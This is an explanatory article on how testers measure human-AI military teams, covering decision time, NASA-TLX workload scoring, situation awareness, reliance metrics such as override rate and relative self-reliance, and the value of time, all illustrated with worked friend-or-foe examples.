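# Measuring Human-AI Teams in Military Operations: Decision Time, Workload, Situation Awareness, Reliance and Mission Outcomes

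## What the measures record and how their validity is judged

A human-AI team in a military operation consists of one or more operators and an AI system that decide or act together. The system may pick out vehicles in video, sort radar contacts, or propose a course of action, a sequence of military actions that a commander can accept or refuse. A common measure of such a system is its hit rate, the share of real targets it correctly detects or identifies. Researchers and military testers also measure the operators and what they and the system achieve together. These measures fall into five kinds: time to decision, workload, situation awareness, reliance, and mission outcomes.

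### A crew and its aid

Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, examined a concept for future US Army combat vehicles. Seven soldiers ride in one vehicle and control it and two uncrewed vehicles. Two soldiers operate each of the three vehicles, and the seventh can serve as commander. Suppose, for illustration, that this crew is advancing to find the enemy, and that an AI aid draws a box around anything in the camera feeds that it classes as an enemy vehicle.

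In one trial run, 100 vehicles come into view, of which 20 are hostile. The aid boxes 18 of the 20, a hit rate of 90 percent. It also boxes 12 harmless trucks, but these errors do not affect the hit rate. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, calls the hit rate "recall" and also lists "precision", the share of positive classifications that are correct. Here precision is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent.

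Both figures describe the aid before any soldier has reacted to it. They do not measure how long a gunner needs to check a box, whether 30 boxes leave anyone enough attention for the radio, or whether the crew knows what lies behind the tree line. They also do not determine the team's hit rate. If the gunners wrongly dismiss two of the 18 correct boxes and find one of the two vehicles that the aid missed, the team identifies 17 of 20, one fewer than the aid alone. The gunners' review may still be worthwhile if they also reject nine of the 12 false boxes.

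*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warns that people working with AI support may do objectively worse than people working without it. The manual accordingly requires testers to assess not only the model but also whether users can predict the system's actions and can recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

### The five kinds of measure

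Time to decision is the time from a stated starting event to a committed human decision. Testers measure it in seconds or minutes, using system logs or recordings of the run. The result depends on which starting event they choose. Suppose a truck comes into view, the aid draws a box around it four seconds later, the gunner looks at the box 11 seconds after that, and the commander gives an order 40 seconds after the truck first appeared. The decision took 40 seconds from the truck's appearance, 36 from the box's appearance, or 25 from the gunner's look. NATO's *Code of Best Practice for C2 Assessment* (2002), a handbook on evaluating command and control, separates the time to react to an event, which includes noticing it, from the time to perform a task such as making a decision.

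Workload is the demand that a task places on an operator's limited mental capacity. Each operator usually reports it on a questionnaire after the run. On NASA-TLX, for example, operators rate six sources of workload, and the ratings yield a score in points. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, guidance from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, tells testers to consider objective measures such as task time or error rate before using a survey, but lists operator workload among the things that surveys address best. Huang and colleagues also consider workload as the percentage of a shift that a person's tasks fill. The Department of Defense manual uses "workload" and "response time" to describe the system rather than the soldier. Workload there means how much work the system can handle, and response time means how quickly it responds to inputs.

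Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. To measure it, testers question an operator during a simulated run, asking, for example, where the nearest hostile vehicle is, what it is doing and where it will be in a minute. They then compare the answers with the simulation's own record. In SAGAT, testers freeze the simulation and blank the displays before asking the questions, then calculate the share of correct answers. In SPAM, they leave the displays visible and mainly measure how many seconds the operator takes to answer.

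Measuring reliance requires a record of the aid's recommendation, the operator's decision, and what the contact really was, for every contact. The simplest summary is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the operator rejects or changes. Testers can calculate it without knowing what each contact was, but it does not show whether the operator was right to override the aid. The gunners above rejected 11 of 30 boxes, two correct and nine false, for an override rate of 37 percent. A second crew that rejected 11 correct boxes and accepted all 12 false ones would have the same rate. Testers want to know how far the crew shows appropriate reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. They therefore have to count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice), which requires knowing what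 each contact was.

Observers record mission outcomes for the whole force at the end of a run or an operation. They might record, for example, whether a section took a crossroads, how many vehicles it and the enemy lost, and whether it fired on civilians. Mission effectiveness is how far the operation achieved its purpose, taking losses and unintended harm into account. The outcomes are a mix of yes-or-no results, counts and ratios, so there is no natural way to add them up.

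### Why a crew's average is not a team score

Workload and awareness are states of individual people, such as whether a gunner is overloaded or knows about a second truck. Reliance, decision time and outcomes arise from the crew and the aid working together. A gunner can override the aid only after it recommends something, and decision time includes the aid's processing, the gunner's check and the conversation between gunner and commander.

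Averaging individual workload scores into a team score can hide a bottleneck. Suppose six of the seven soldiers rate their workload at 30 out of 100 and the commander rates hers at 95. The mean is 39, the same as in a crew where everyone reports 39. But if every identification needs the commander's approval, only the first crew has a queue. Huang and colleagues illustrate this kind of bottleneck, in which one critical person's high workload holds up the team. Using the highest score instead of the mean would reveal the problem, but only because the analyst already knows that decisions run through the commander, since a driver who reported 95 might not delay anyone.

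Averaging awareness scores across a crew causes a different problem, because the average doesn't show whether crew members know the same things. If two gunners each answer five of ten questions correctly, their average is five whether they know the same five answers or all ten between them. In the second case, they must talk to each other for the crew to use all ten. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, that teammates' knowledge of the mission need not be identical so long as it lets them work together.

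*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 study, states the general principle that team performance can't be divided into individual performances or calculated by adding them together. Wojton and colleagues go further, claiming that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. Both draw on earlier research about teams and report no test of their own. The stronger claim is easy to read too much into, because individual scores still help to explain failures. Wojton and colleagues themselves list human attention, fatigue and judgment among the possible causes of a breakdown between human and machine.

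In *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, Singh (2025) held technical performance constant in a task of classifying improvised explosive devices and changed only how the human was integrated. The results changed significantly. One arrangement used a threshold that fell after each correct AI decision, to represent growing trust, and rose by 20 percent after an encounter with a device. Because this rule only approximates a soldier's trust, the size of the effect may not carry over to real crews. The study still shows that a team's results cannot be inferred from the accuracy of its AI aid alone.

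### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

Military assessors separate measures of performance, which record how well someone did a task, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the mission succeeded. The CIMIC Centre of Excellence, which publishes a handbook on civil-military cooperation for NATO forces, says that measures of performance track whether actions are accomplished and measures of effectiveness track progress toward an intended new state of affairs. McCormick (2010), an instructor at the US Army's staff college, matches them to outputs and outcomes, terms used in evaluating public programs.

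Usage varies, and NATO acknowledges that no single definition exists. Its hierarchy has five levels. The lowest covers properties of the equipment, such as the bandwidth of the crew's video link. Above that, in ascending order, are measures of performance, the effect of command and control in its operational context, the success of the force, and policy outcomes. Time to decision, workload, awareness and reliance are all below the success of the force, so a crew can improve on all four and still lose the crossroads.

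Testers nevertheless rely on the lower levels, partly for statistical reasons. One run of the trial produces a single victory or defeat but 100 identifications, each with its own time. DOT&E prefers continuous measures, such as time or distance, to hit-or-miss ones because they almost always need fewer trials and retain more information. The range at which a sensor detected a target is more informative than the mere fact of detection. Cost is another reason to use the lower levels. A better reason, as Wojton and colleagues argue, is that mission outcomes alone do not expose a team's vulnerabilities. For example, a crew that accepts every false box will still win cleanly on a day when no civilian trucks use the road.

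A tester who substitutes a measure of performance for a measure of effectiveness is relying on a causal hypothesis. McCormick gives an example from stability operations, in which increasing foot patrols is expected to make the population more secure, and greater security is expected to reduce violence. Patrols are easy to count, but the count is informative about violence only if both links hold. If patrols increase and measured violence does not fall, the theory may be wrong, perhaps because the patrols antagonized people, or the indicator may be wrong, since police figures cover only reported crime. McCormick recommends measuring along the whole chain and revising whichever part fails.

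For the vehicle crew, the chain might be that the aid shortens identification, so the crew fires earlier and the section loses fewer vehicles. But if the crew has to wait four minutes for permission to fire, saving ten seconds on identification barely changes when it fires. The result is worse if the crew is quicker because it has stopped checking. NATO observes that speed and accuracy often trade off, and asks assessors to state any speed together with a minimum accuracy. A substitute measure therefore deserves trust when evidence supports each link in the chain under the conditions of use, and when crews cannot improve the score in ways that harm the mission. DOT&E similarly requires that good scores correspond to desired operational performance.

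That correspondence is often unproven. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) raises a similar concern about human measures such as reaction time and accuracy, which may miss much of what people contribute in a complex, changing setting. NATO considers relevance more important than precision, so it would accept a rough estimate of something that matters.

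Some evaluators combine several results into one score. In an example from National Academies slides, a team starts with 1,000 points and loses points through weighted penalties for missed waypoints, missed photographs, alarms and warnings. The weight is 393.22 for an alarm and 112.02 for a warning, so an alarm counts about three and a half times as much. Although the calculation is exact, the weights reflect priorities, and the slides tie them to context. Two teams with the same score may have failed at quite different things.

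### The vocabulary of validity

NATO defines validity as the degree to which a measure captures the attribute of interest and nothing else. A score can have some of the properties below without the others.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure when conditions stay the same. If the commander rates two nearly identical runs at 40 and 85, her score is unreliable. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. A log may time the commander's button press to the millisecond on every run, even though she decides several seconds before she presses.

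A measure is sensitive if it changes when the thing it is meant to capture changes. For example, doubling the number of contacts should raise the gunners' workload ratings. If the ratings stay flat while the gunners begin to miss radio calls, the questionnaire is probably not sensitive enough for this crew.

Convergent validity is agreement between measures that are meant to capture the same thing. For example, gunners who report high workload should generally be those whose tasks fill most of their time.

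Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts an outcome that matters. An awareness score has it if gunners who answer more questions correctly are later more likely to spot vehicles that the aid missed. The substitutes discussed above need predictive validity, but a measure that forecasts an outcome in one setting can fail in another where the causal chain is different.

Intrusiveness is how much measuring disturbs the work. Freezing the screen interrupts a gunner who is tracking a truck, and asking him about the nearest hostile vehicle may prompt him to look for one. Automatic logging barely disturbs the work, but it cannot record what the gunner understood.

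Some existing measures meet these standards better than others. The National Academies regard workload and situation awareness as extensively studied and validated in work with automation, but find that the reliability and validity of competing measures of trust and of users' understanding of AI still need to be established. The Department of Defense guidebook, published three years later, describes models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". These judgments are compatible because the older measures describe one operator at a time, and validated scores for each of seven soldiers do not provide a validated score for the crew.

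| Kind of measure | Question it answers | Most obvious weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | How long from the starting event to a committed human decision? | A fast wrong decision scores well |
| Workload | How much of the operator's mental capacity does the task take? | It usually depends on the operator's own report |
| Situation awareness | Does the operator know what is there, what it means and what comes next? | The questions can interrupt or steer the operator |
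| Reliance | Does the operator follow the aid when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong? | The override rate alone cannot separate good rejections from bad ones |
| Mission outcomes | Did the operation achieve its purpose, and at what cost? | Each run gives few results, and luck affects them |

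## Theory of reliance, overrides and the value of time

The override rate alone cannot show whether operators gain anything by departing from an aid's advice, so researchers have proposed several other measures. An invented friend-or-foe task makes these measures easy to compare because they can all be calculated from the same few counts.

A crew has to classify 100 contacts as friend or foe. For each contact, an operator makes a first judgement, sees the aid's recommendation and then makes a final decision. The operator's first judgement and the aid's recommendation are both right on 74 contacts. Only the operator is right on 6, only the aid on 16, and neither on 4. Working alone, the operator would therefore get 80 right and the aid 90. These figures are accuracies rather than hit rates because they include correctly classified friends. Since there are only two possible answers, the operator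 and the aid disagree only when one of them is right and the other wrong, which happens on 22 contacts (6 + 16).

Three teams face these contacts and make the same first judgements. Team A accepts all advice, so it makes no overrides and gets 90 right. Team B switches to the aid's answer on 12 of the 16 contacts where only the aid is right, and keeps its own answer on all 6 where only the operator is right. It makes 10 overrides and gets 92 right. Team C switches on 8 of the 16 and keeps its own answer on 2 of the 6, so it also makes 10 overrides but gets only 84 right.

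### What an override rate leaves open

Teams B and C have the same override rate and finish eight right decisions apart. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how large such a gap can get. In a task with two possible answers, each override of wrong advice adds a right decision to the aid's total and each override of right advice removes one. Hence:

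final accuracy = the aid's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

Team B gets 90 + 6 − 4 = 92 and Team C gets 90 + 2 − 8 = 84. If operators override a 90-percent-accurate aid on 10 percent of contacts, their final accuracy can range from 80 percent, if every override is a mistake, to 100 percent, if they catch every error.

The same algebra limits how often a crew can override the aid and still improve on it. This aid makes 10 errors per 100 contacts, so a crew that overrides it more than 20 times must make more wrong overrides than correct ones and will do worse than the aid alone. The limit is higher for a less accurate aid. If the aid is 70 percent accurate, a crew can improve on it only by overriding less than 60 percent of its advice.

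Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate what operators would achieve if they could not tell good advice from bad. A crew that picked its ten overrides at random would get 82 decisions right on average, so Team C's 84 is hardly better than chance. Their score for the quality of reliance places a team between the worst and best possible results at its override rate. Team B scores 0.6 and Team C 0.2. The score slightly understates Team B's performance because the scale runs up to 100 right decisions, but the crew had no reason to question the four contacts on which operator and aid made the same mistake. Given those first judgements, ten overrides could have achieved at most 92. Schoeffer and colleagues study settings in which the operator sees the advice straight away, so their score does not account for a first judgement.

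### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, build the first judgement into the measure. They define two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the human was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the human switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the human was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the human held firm.

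Team B has a relative AI reliance of 75 percent (12 out of 16) and a relative self-reliance of 100 percent. Team C's figures are 50 percent and 33 percent. Team A always accepts the AI's advice, so it scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second. A perfect team would score 100 percent on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that any team will, because some AI errors are random and give the operator no sign that something is wrong.

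Both rates leave out the 78 contacts on which operator and aid agree. If the operator's first judgement, the aid's advice and the final answer are all "foe", nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the aid or on himself. Excluding these contacts has a large effect on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Ten took the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, and ten used the definitions of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental. On the traditional view, Team B's over-reliance is 40 percent, because it accepted 4 of the aid's 10 wrong recommendations. Under the definitions of Schemmer and colleagues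 it is zero, because the operator never gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice.

Both figures are correct. A commander needs the 40 percent to know what share of the aid's errors get past the crew, while a trainer needs the zero to know whether operators give way to the aid too easily. A figure for "over-reliance" is close to useless without its denominator, and Raees and Papangelis find no agreement on a common metric.

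The two rates also determine when a team beats its aid. Schemmer and colleagues compare what the human rescues with what the human spoils:

relative self-reliance × (cases where only the human was right) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (cases where only the AI was right)

For Team B, 6 is greater than 4, so the team beats the aid by two. For Team C, 2 is less than 8, so the team does worse than the aid by six. The condition compares the team only with the aid, so a team whose operators were already better than the aid could satisfy it and still do worse than those operators alone.

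The counts of disagreements matter as much as the rates. Suppose the army replaces the aid with one that is 93 percent accurate but makes nearly the same mistakes as the operators. Both are right on 79 contacts, only the aid on 14, only the operator on 1, and neither on 6. If Team B's two rates stay the same, it now gets between 90 and 91 right, fewer than the 92 it got with the less accurate aid and the 93 the new aid would get alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that benchmark accuracy reflects the value of an AI's signal by itself, whereas what matters for an assisted human is the joint value of the AI's signal and the human's own. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to calculate how much information each party's decisions contain that the other has not used.

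### Separating misplaced reliance from poor discrimination

Judging each decision by its outcome can count a sensible decision as an error. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time on a certain kind of contact and the operator is right half the time, following the aid is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that results from judging by outcome. A team that outperforms the human alone but not the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet researchers who sort its errors by outcome often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they class as over-reliance.

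Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when its judgement differs from the human's own. Teams B and C each followed the aid on 12 of the 22 disagreements, so both have a reliance level of 55 percent. Team C was right to follow it on 8 of those contacts and wrong on 4. The framework then compares four scores, calculated here with one point for each right decision.

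The baseline is the score of the better party working alone, 90 points. The benchmark is what an ideally rational decision-maker would score by choosing between the operator's answer and the aid's on every contact. If this decision-maker can always tell which of them is right, the benchmark is 96, since only the four shared errors remain. The appropriate reliance level is then 16 out of 22, or 73 percent. The third score is the best a rational decision-maker could achieve by following the aid exactly as often as the real team did, which was 12 times. This decision-maker would follow the aid only on contacts where it is right, and score 74 + 12 + 6 = 92. The last score is the team's own.

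The difference between the benchmark and the third score is the loss from misplaced reliance, which means following the aid too often or too rarely. The difference between the third score and the team's own score is the loss from following the aid on the wrong contacts, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 90 | 92 | 84 |
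| Override rate | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Reliance level | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Points lost through misplaced reliance | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Points lost through poor discrimination | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Teams B and C both lose four points because they follow the aid too rarely. Team C loses eight more because it can't tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the available gain, here 96 − 90 = 6, so that results from different tasks can be compared. The remedies also differ, since Team B might only need to be told how accurate the aid is, while telling Team C the same thing could raise its reliance level without improving its choice of the contacts for which it follows the aid. Guo and colleagues concede that, in practice, an action that reduces one loss will probably affect the other too.

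The framework's weak point is its benchmark. A score of 96 is achievable only if operators can see something that separates every good recommendation from every bad one. Suppose the only clue is camouflage netting. Of the 22 disputed contacts, 8 are under nets, and there the operator is right on 5 and the aid on 3. The other 14 are in the open, where the operator is right on 1 and the aid on 13. The best policy is then for operators to keep their own judgement under nets and follow the aid in the open, which scores 74 + 5 + 13 = 92. Against that benchmark, Team B has no shortfall. With no clue, the best policy is always to follow the aid, so the benchmark falls to the baseline and the gain used as the divisor is zero. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating two bounds. The upper bound treats every observation as a separate situation, which overstates what anyone could know. The lower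 bound groups similar observations and checks the result on held-out data.

Their reanalysis of earlier experiments suggests that the separation is useful. Bansal and colleagues had found that AI explanations did not help people answer law-school admission questions, and attributed this to the explanations making people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination. In another study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would hardly have beaten it, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a team advantage.

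Later results fit the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the effect did not differ measurably between good and bad advice, so the gain doesn't show that people had learned to tell them apart. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations by example raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, changes that an average of the two rates could have hidden.

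### What a minute is worth

None of these measures includes time. Schoeffer and colleagues explicitly exclude efficiency from decision quality, and the scoring rule that Guo and colleagues use depends only on the decision and the truth. Taking an hour over each contact would not lower a crew's score on either measure.

Suppose now that all 100 contacts arrive during a 60-minute watch. Team B needs 60 seconds per contact, so it decides 60 of them, about 55 rightly and 5 wrongly. Team C needs 30 seconds and decides all 100, 84 rightly and 16 wrongly. Let a right decision be worth one point, an undecided contact nothing, and let an error cost *c* points. Without rounding, the scores are:

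Team B: 55.2 − 4.8*c*

Team C: 84 − 16*c*

Team C makes 28.8 more right decisions than Team B but also 11.2 more errors. Team B is therefore better only if *c*, the harm of a wrong identification relative to the benefit of a right one, is greater than 28.8 ÷ 11.2, or about 2.6. The commander should prefer the faster Team C if *c* is 2 and the more careful Team B if *c* is 5. The system log records decision times and answers, but *c* has to come from a judgement about the mission's purpose. Whenever the faster team makes both more right decisions and more errors, the two teams cannot be ranked until someone sets *c*.

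Some teams can be ranked without knowing how much harm an error does. Team A, which only has to accept what the aid proposes, can easily decide all 100 contacts, 90 rightly and 10 wrongly. It makes more right decisions and fewer wrong ones than Team C, so Team C's review is worse than no review. Team B's care makes it better than Team A only if an error does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a right decision does good. This threshold is much higher than the 2.6 and arguably more relevant, since a team can always simply accept the advice.

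The break-even cost also depends on how busy the watch is. If only 50 contacts arrive, Team B decides them all, Team C has no use for the time it saves, and Team B is better at any cost of error. With the same mix of easy and hard contacts, the break-even cost is 1.5 for 80 contacts and about 3.2 for 120. In this calculation, faster decisions have no value until contacts start to queue, though they would if delay itself did harm, for instance because a hostile contact fires first. A trial that measures seconds per decision when contacts arrive slowly therefore can't show what those seconds are worth in a busy hour.

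Whether Team B or Team C does better can depend on what happens to the 40 contacts that Team B never reaches. If Team B loses half a point for each, because some are hostile and go unchallenged, the break-even penalty for an error rises from 2.6 to about 4.4. If the aid's recommendation instead takes effect automatically when nobody has looked at a contact, Team B finishes with about 91 right and 9 wrong, and does better than Team C however heavily errors are penalized. But this second rule lets a machine decide 40 contacts alone, which a commander may be unwilling or forbidden to allow.

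A single *c* is a simplification too, because calling a friend a foe and calling a foe a friend have different consequences. If Team B made 8 errors per 100 decisions, all of them friends called foes, and Team C made 16, all of them foes called friends, Team C would still do less harm if calling a friend a foe were more than twice as harmful. Schoeffer and colleagues allow unequal weights, using a score from machine learning that can penalise accepting wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice. But a friendly crew under fire is in the same danger whether the operator accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, so a military tester would want weights based on the consequence of the error.

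Some simulations implicitly assign a value to time. In the explosive-device simulation described earlier, Singh and Szajnfarber recorded travel time and the number of devices hit as separate results. One of their arrangements lets the human replace the recommended route with a safer one if the expected travel time is within 15 percent of the shortest. This limit is the same whether the detour avoids one device or ten. They also found that enlarging the map while keeping the density of devices the same greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others, so a trade-off between time and safety that suits one area may not suit another.

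### The first judgement as an intervention

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires the operator to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may change the behaviour the tester wants to observe. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case is prepared for it, may cling to the first answer, and might have acted differently if the advice had come at once. They call their measure an approximation of real behaviour. Most of the field shares this problem, since 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants make a first decision.

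The effect of deciding first varies in size and even in direction. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Those who could answer alone before ChatGPT's help became available finished with 66.7 percent correct, against 48.8 percent for those who had the help from the start. The group that could answer alone first also used about twice as many prompts. Because the help was always accurate, the experiment could not show whether these participants would have spotted unreliable advice.

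The results differed where the AI did make errors. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that people who decided first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were less accurate overall, because they were worse at choosing when to follow it. Guo and colleagues found something similar in a study of predicted re-arrest, where deciding first reduced the loss from misplaced reliance but slightly increased discrimination loss. These are only two reanalyses, but both suggest that deciding first improves how much a team relies on the AI while worsening its choice of when to do so. A tester who uses the two rates to predict how a crew will behave without that step should expect to misjudge both how much and how selectively the crew will rely on the AI.

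The first judgement may not be independent of the AI either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with help from two models, one of which was trained on too many cases of dengue fever. They noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence people's estimates before they saw any advice on the current case. In the friend-or-foe task, an aid that labels contacts "foe" too often might lead operators to do the same. Their first judgements would then match the aid's errors, and both rates would exclude those contacts as agreement. The rates would therefore miss more of the aid's influence as that influence grew.

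Recording the first judgement also takes time. Suppose it takes 10 of Team B's 60 seconds and 10 of Team C's 30. Without that step, and with accuracy unchanged, Team B would decide 72 contacts instead of 60, while Team C, which already decides all 100, would gain nothing. The break-even cost of error would fall from 2.6 to about 1.7. The measurement therefore biases the comparison against Team B, which is short of time.

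Testers can avoid some of this by asking for first judgements on only a sample of contacts, or in separate runs. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on cases that people solved unaided and using it to estimate what an operator would have answered alone. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model that infers reliance from final decisions alone. Both approaches leave the task undisturbed, but they estimate the first judgement instead of observing it.

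When a crew decides together, researchers must also decide whose first judgement counts. In the quiz matches of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human team-mates confer and agree on one answer before they see suggestions from two AI systems. They may then keep their answer, adopt an AI's, or give a new one. The same method can be used for a gunner and a commander who have to agree, although conferring takes time. A new answer, however, falls outside the theory. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliance narrowly, as selecting one of two predictions, and Schemmer and colleagues class a right answer that neither party first gave as collaboration instead of reliance. Such answers don't arise when the only choices are friend and foe, but they do when the crew must name the type of vehicle or may send a drone for a closer look.

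For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice, one of the measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews. It measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. If a gunner first estimates the range at 2,000 metres, the aid gives 3,000 and he settles on 2,400, the weight of advice is 40 percent. Like the override rate, it does not show whether he was right to change his estimate.

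### Too few errors to score

Team B's perfect relative self-reliance is based on six contacts. A crew that holds firm only 54 percent of the time in the long run has about a one in forty chance of holding firm on all six, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 54 to 100 percent. The interval for Team C's two out of six runs from 4 to 78 percent. Team B's lead over Team A is even less certain, because it comes from ten overrides, of which six were correct. A crew whose overrides were right only half the time, and so added nothing on average, would get six or more out of ten right in 38 percent of watches.

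Schoeffer and colleagues similarly warn about small trials. If an aid is right on 7 of 10 cases and people who cannot tell good advice from bad override it on 3, they will beat the aid by luck about 18 percent of the time. A larger trial doesn't always help. If the aid is right on 60 of 100 cases and the same people override it on only 5, they will beat it about 31 percent of the time.

Relative self-reliance becomes harder to measure as the aid gets more accurate. If the aid errs on 1 percent of contacts and the operator would have been right on 60 percent of those, a tester needs about 5,000 contacts to collect 30 usable cases. Planting errors reduces that number. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86 percent accurate, but they chose the test cases so that it was wrong on half of them. Because both rates are shares within a category, a tester can in principle measure them on such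 a set and then apply them to the realistic mix.

That step assumes that people treat a wrong recommendation the same way whether errors are common or rare. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people instead tend to over-rely on highly accurate aids and under-rely on poor ones. A crew that has just seen the aid fail several times in an hour will be on its guard, so relative self-reliance measured in a test with many planted errors is probably too high for a crew that last saw an error a month ago. Planted errors can still be useful for comparing two interfaces under the same conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how many errors a crew will catch in service.

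### When nobody learns the truth

Analysts can calculate the override rate, the reliance level and the weight of advice without knowing what each contact really was, but they need that information for the other measures of reliance. It is available in a simulation but often missing in combat, and wartime records of how long operators spent on a recommendation do not replace it.

If the aid's accuracy is known, the override rate can still give bounds on the team's accuracy. With 10 percent overrides and a 90-percent-accurate aid, the team's accuracy lies between 80 and 100 percent. But the 90 percent figure comes from tests, and if the enemy's new paint scheme has cut the aid's accuracy to 70 percent, the same override rate implies a team accuracy between 60 and 80 percent. An analyst could not tell from the override log which range applies.

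Cases in which the truth is later established are an unrepresentative sample. A crew may inspect a vehicle it destroyed, but it seldom learns more about one it let pass. Scores based on confirmed cases would therefore include many of the friendly vehicles that the crew mistook for enemies, but few of the enemy vehicles that it misidentified as friendly.

Another approach is to judge the operator's choice rather than its result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that a definition of appropriate reliance must allow for what the decision-maker could know at the time. It proposes as the standard the rate at which an idealised decision-maker with the same information would rely on the model. A tester could establish that standard in training, where the truth is available. In the netting example, training data would show that operators should keep to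 their own judgement when a contact is under nets and follow the aid when it is in the open. An operator in the field who defers to the aid on a netted contact has departed from the best policy, whatever the contact turns out to be, and a reviewer can tell this from the recording alone.

The standard is valid only to the extent that training matches field conditions. Once the enemy starts to hang nets differently, the policy learned in training may be wrong, and an operator who notices the change and correctly departs from the policy will score badly.

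## Validation studies of workload ratings

Testers can check a reliance score against what each contact really was, but they have nothing comparable for workload. Hart and Staveland (1988) introduced the most widely used workload questionnaire in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, where they concede that workload has no physical unit and that there is no "actual" workload to compare a rating with. Researchers therefore validate ratings indirectly, by testing whether they rise when a task gets harder, agree with other signs of load, and predict performance.

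### From six ratings to one score

After a run, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. A higher number means a heavier load on all six scales, so performance runs from good to poor while the other five run from low to high.

The operator also compares the six sources of workload in pairs. There are 15 pairs, and in each the operator picks the source that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times a source wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. To get the overall score, the tester multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the products and divides by 15. A gunner's answers might look like this:

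| Source | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | 340 | 15 | 1,090 |

The weighted score is 1,090 ÷ 15, or 72.7. Many researchers skip the comparisons and report the plain average, called the raw score, which here is 340 ÷ 6, or 56.7. The weights cause the 16-point difference. Giving physical demand no weight adds 9.3 points, since the other five ratings average 66, and giving the highest ratings extra weight adds the remaining 6.7.

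Weights measure how much each factor contributes to workload, while ratings measure how high the demand is. In one of Hart and Staveland's tracking tasks, people named physical demand as the main source of workload but rated it at only 26.

### How Hart and Staveland built the scale

Hart and Staveland wanted to reduce disagreement between people rating the same task. One person may think of workload as time pressure and another as effort, so identical overall ratings can mean different things. Hart and Staveland collected 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to flight simulation. Each person first said which of nine factors mattered most to their own idea of workload, then rated all nine and overall workload.

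Weighting the ratings by these personal definitions reduced the disagreement. The standard deviation fell from 48 percent of the mean for the single overall rating to 39 percent for the weighted score. But the weighted score was not much better at detecting changes in the task. In one tracking experiment, a change that strongly affected performance explained only about 9 percent of the variance in weighted scores, which Hart and Staveland considered too little for a valid technique. They therefore cut the factors to six and asked people to weight them for the specific task instead.

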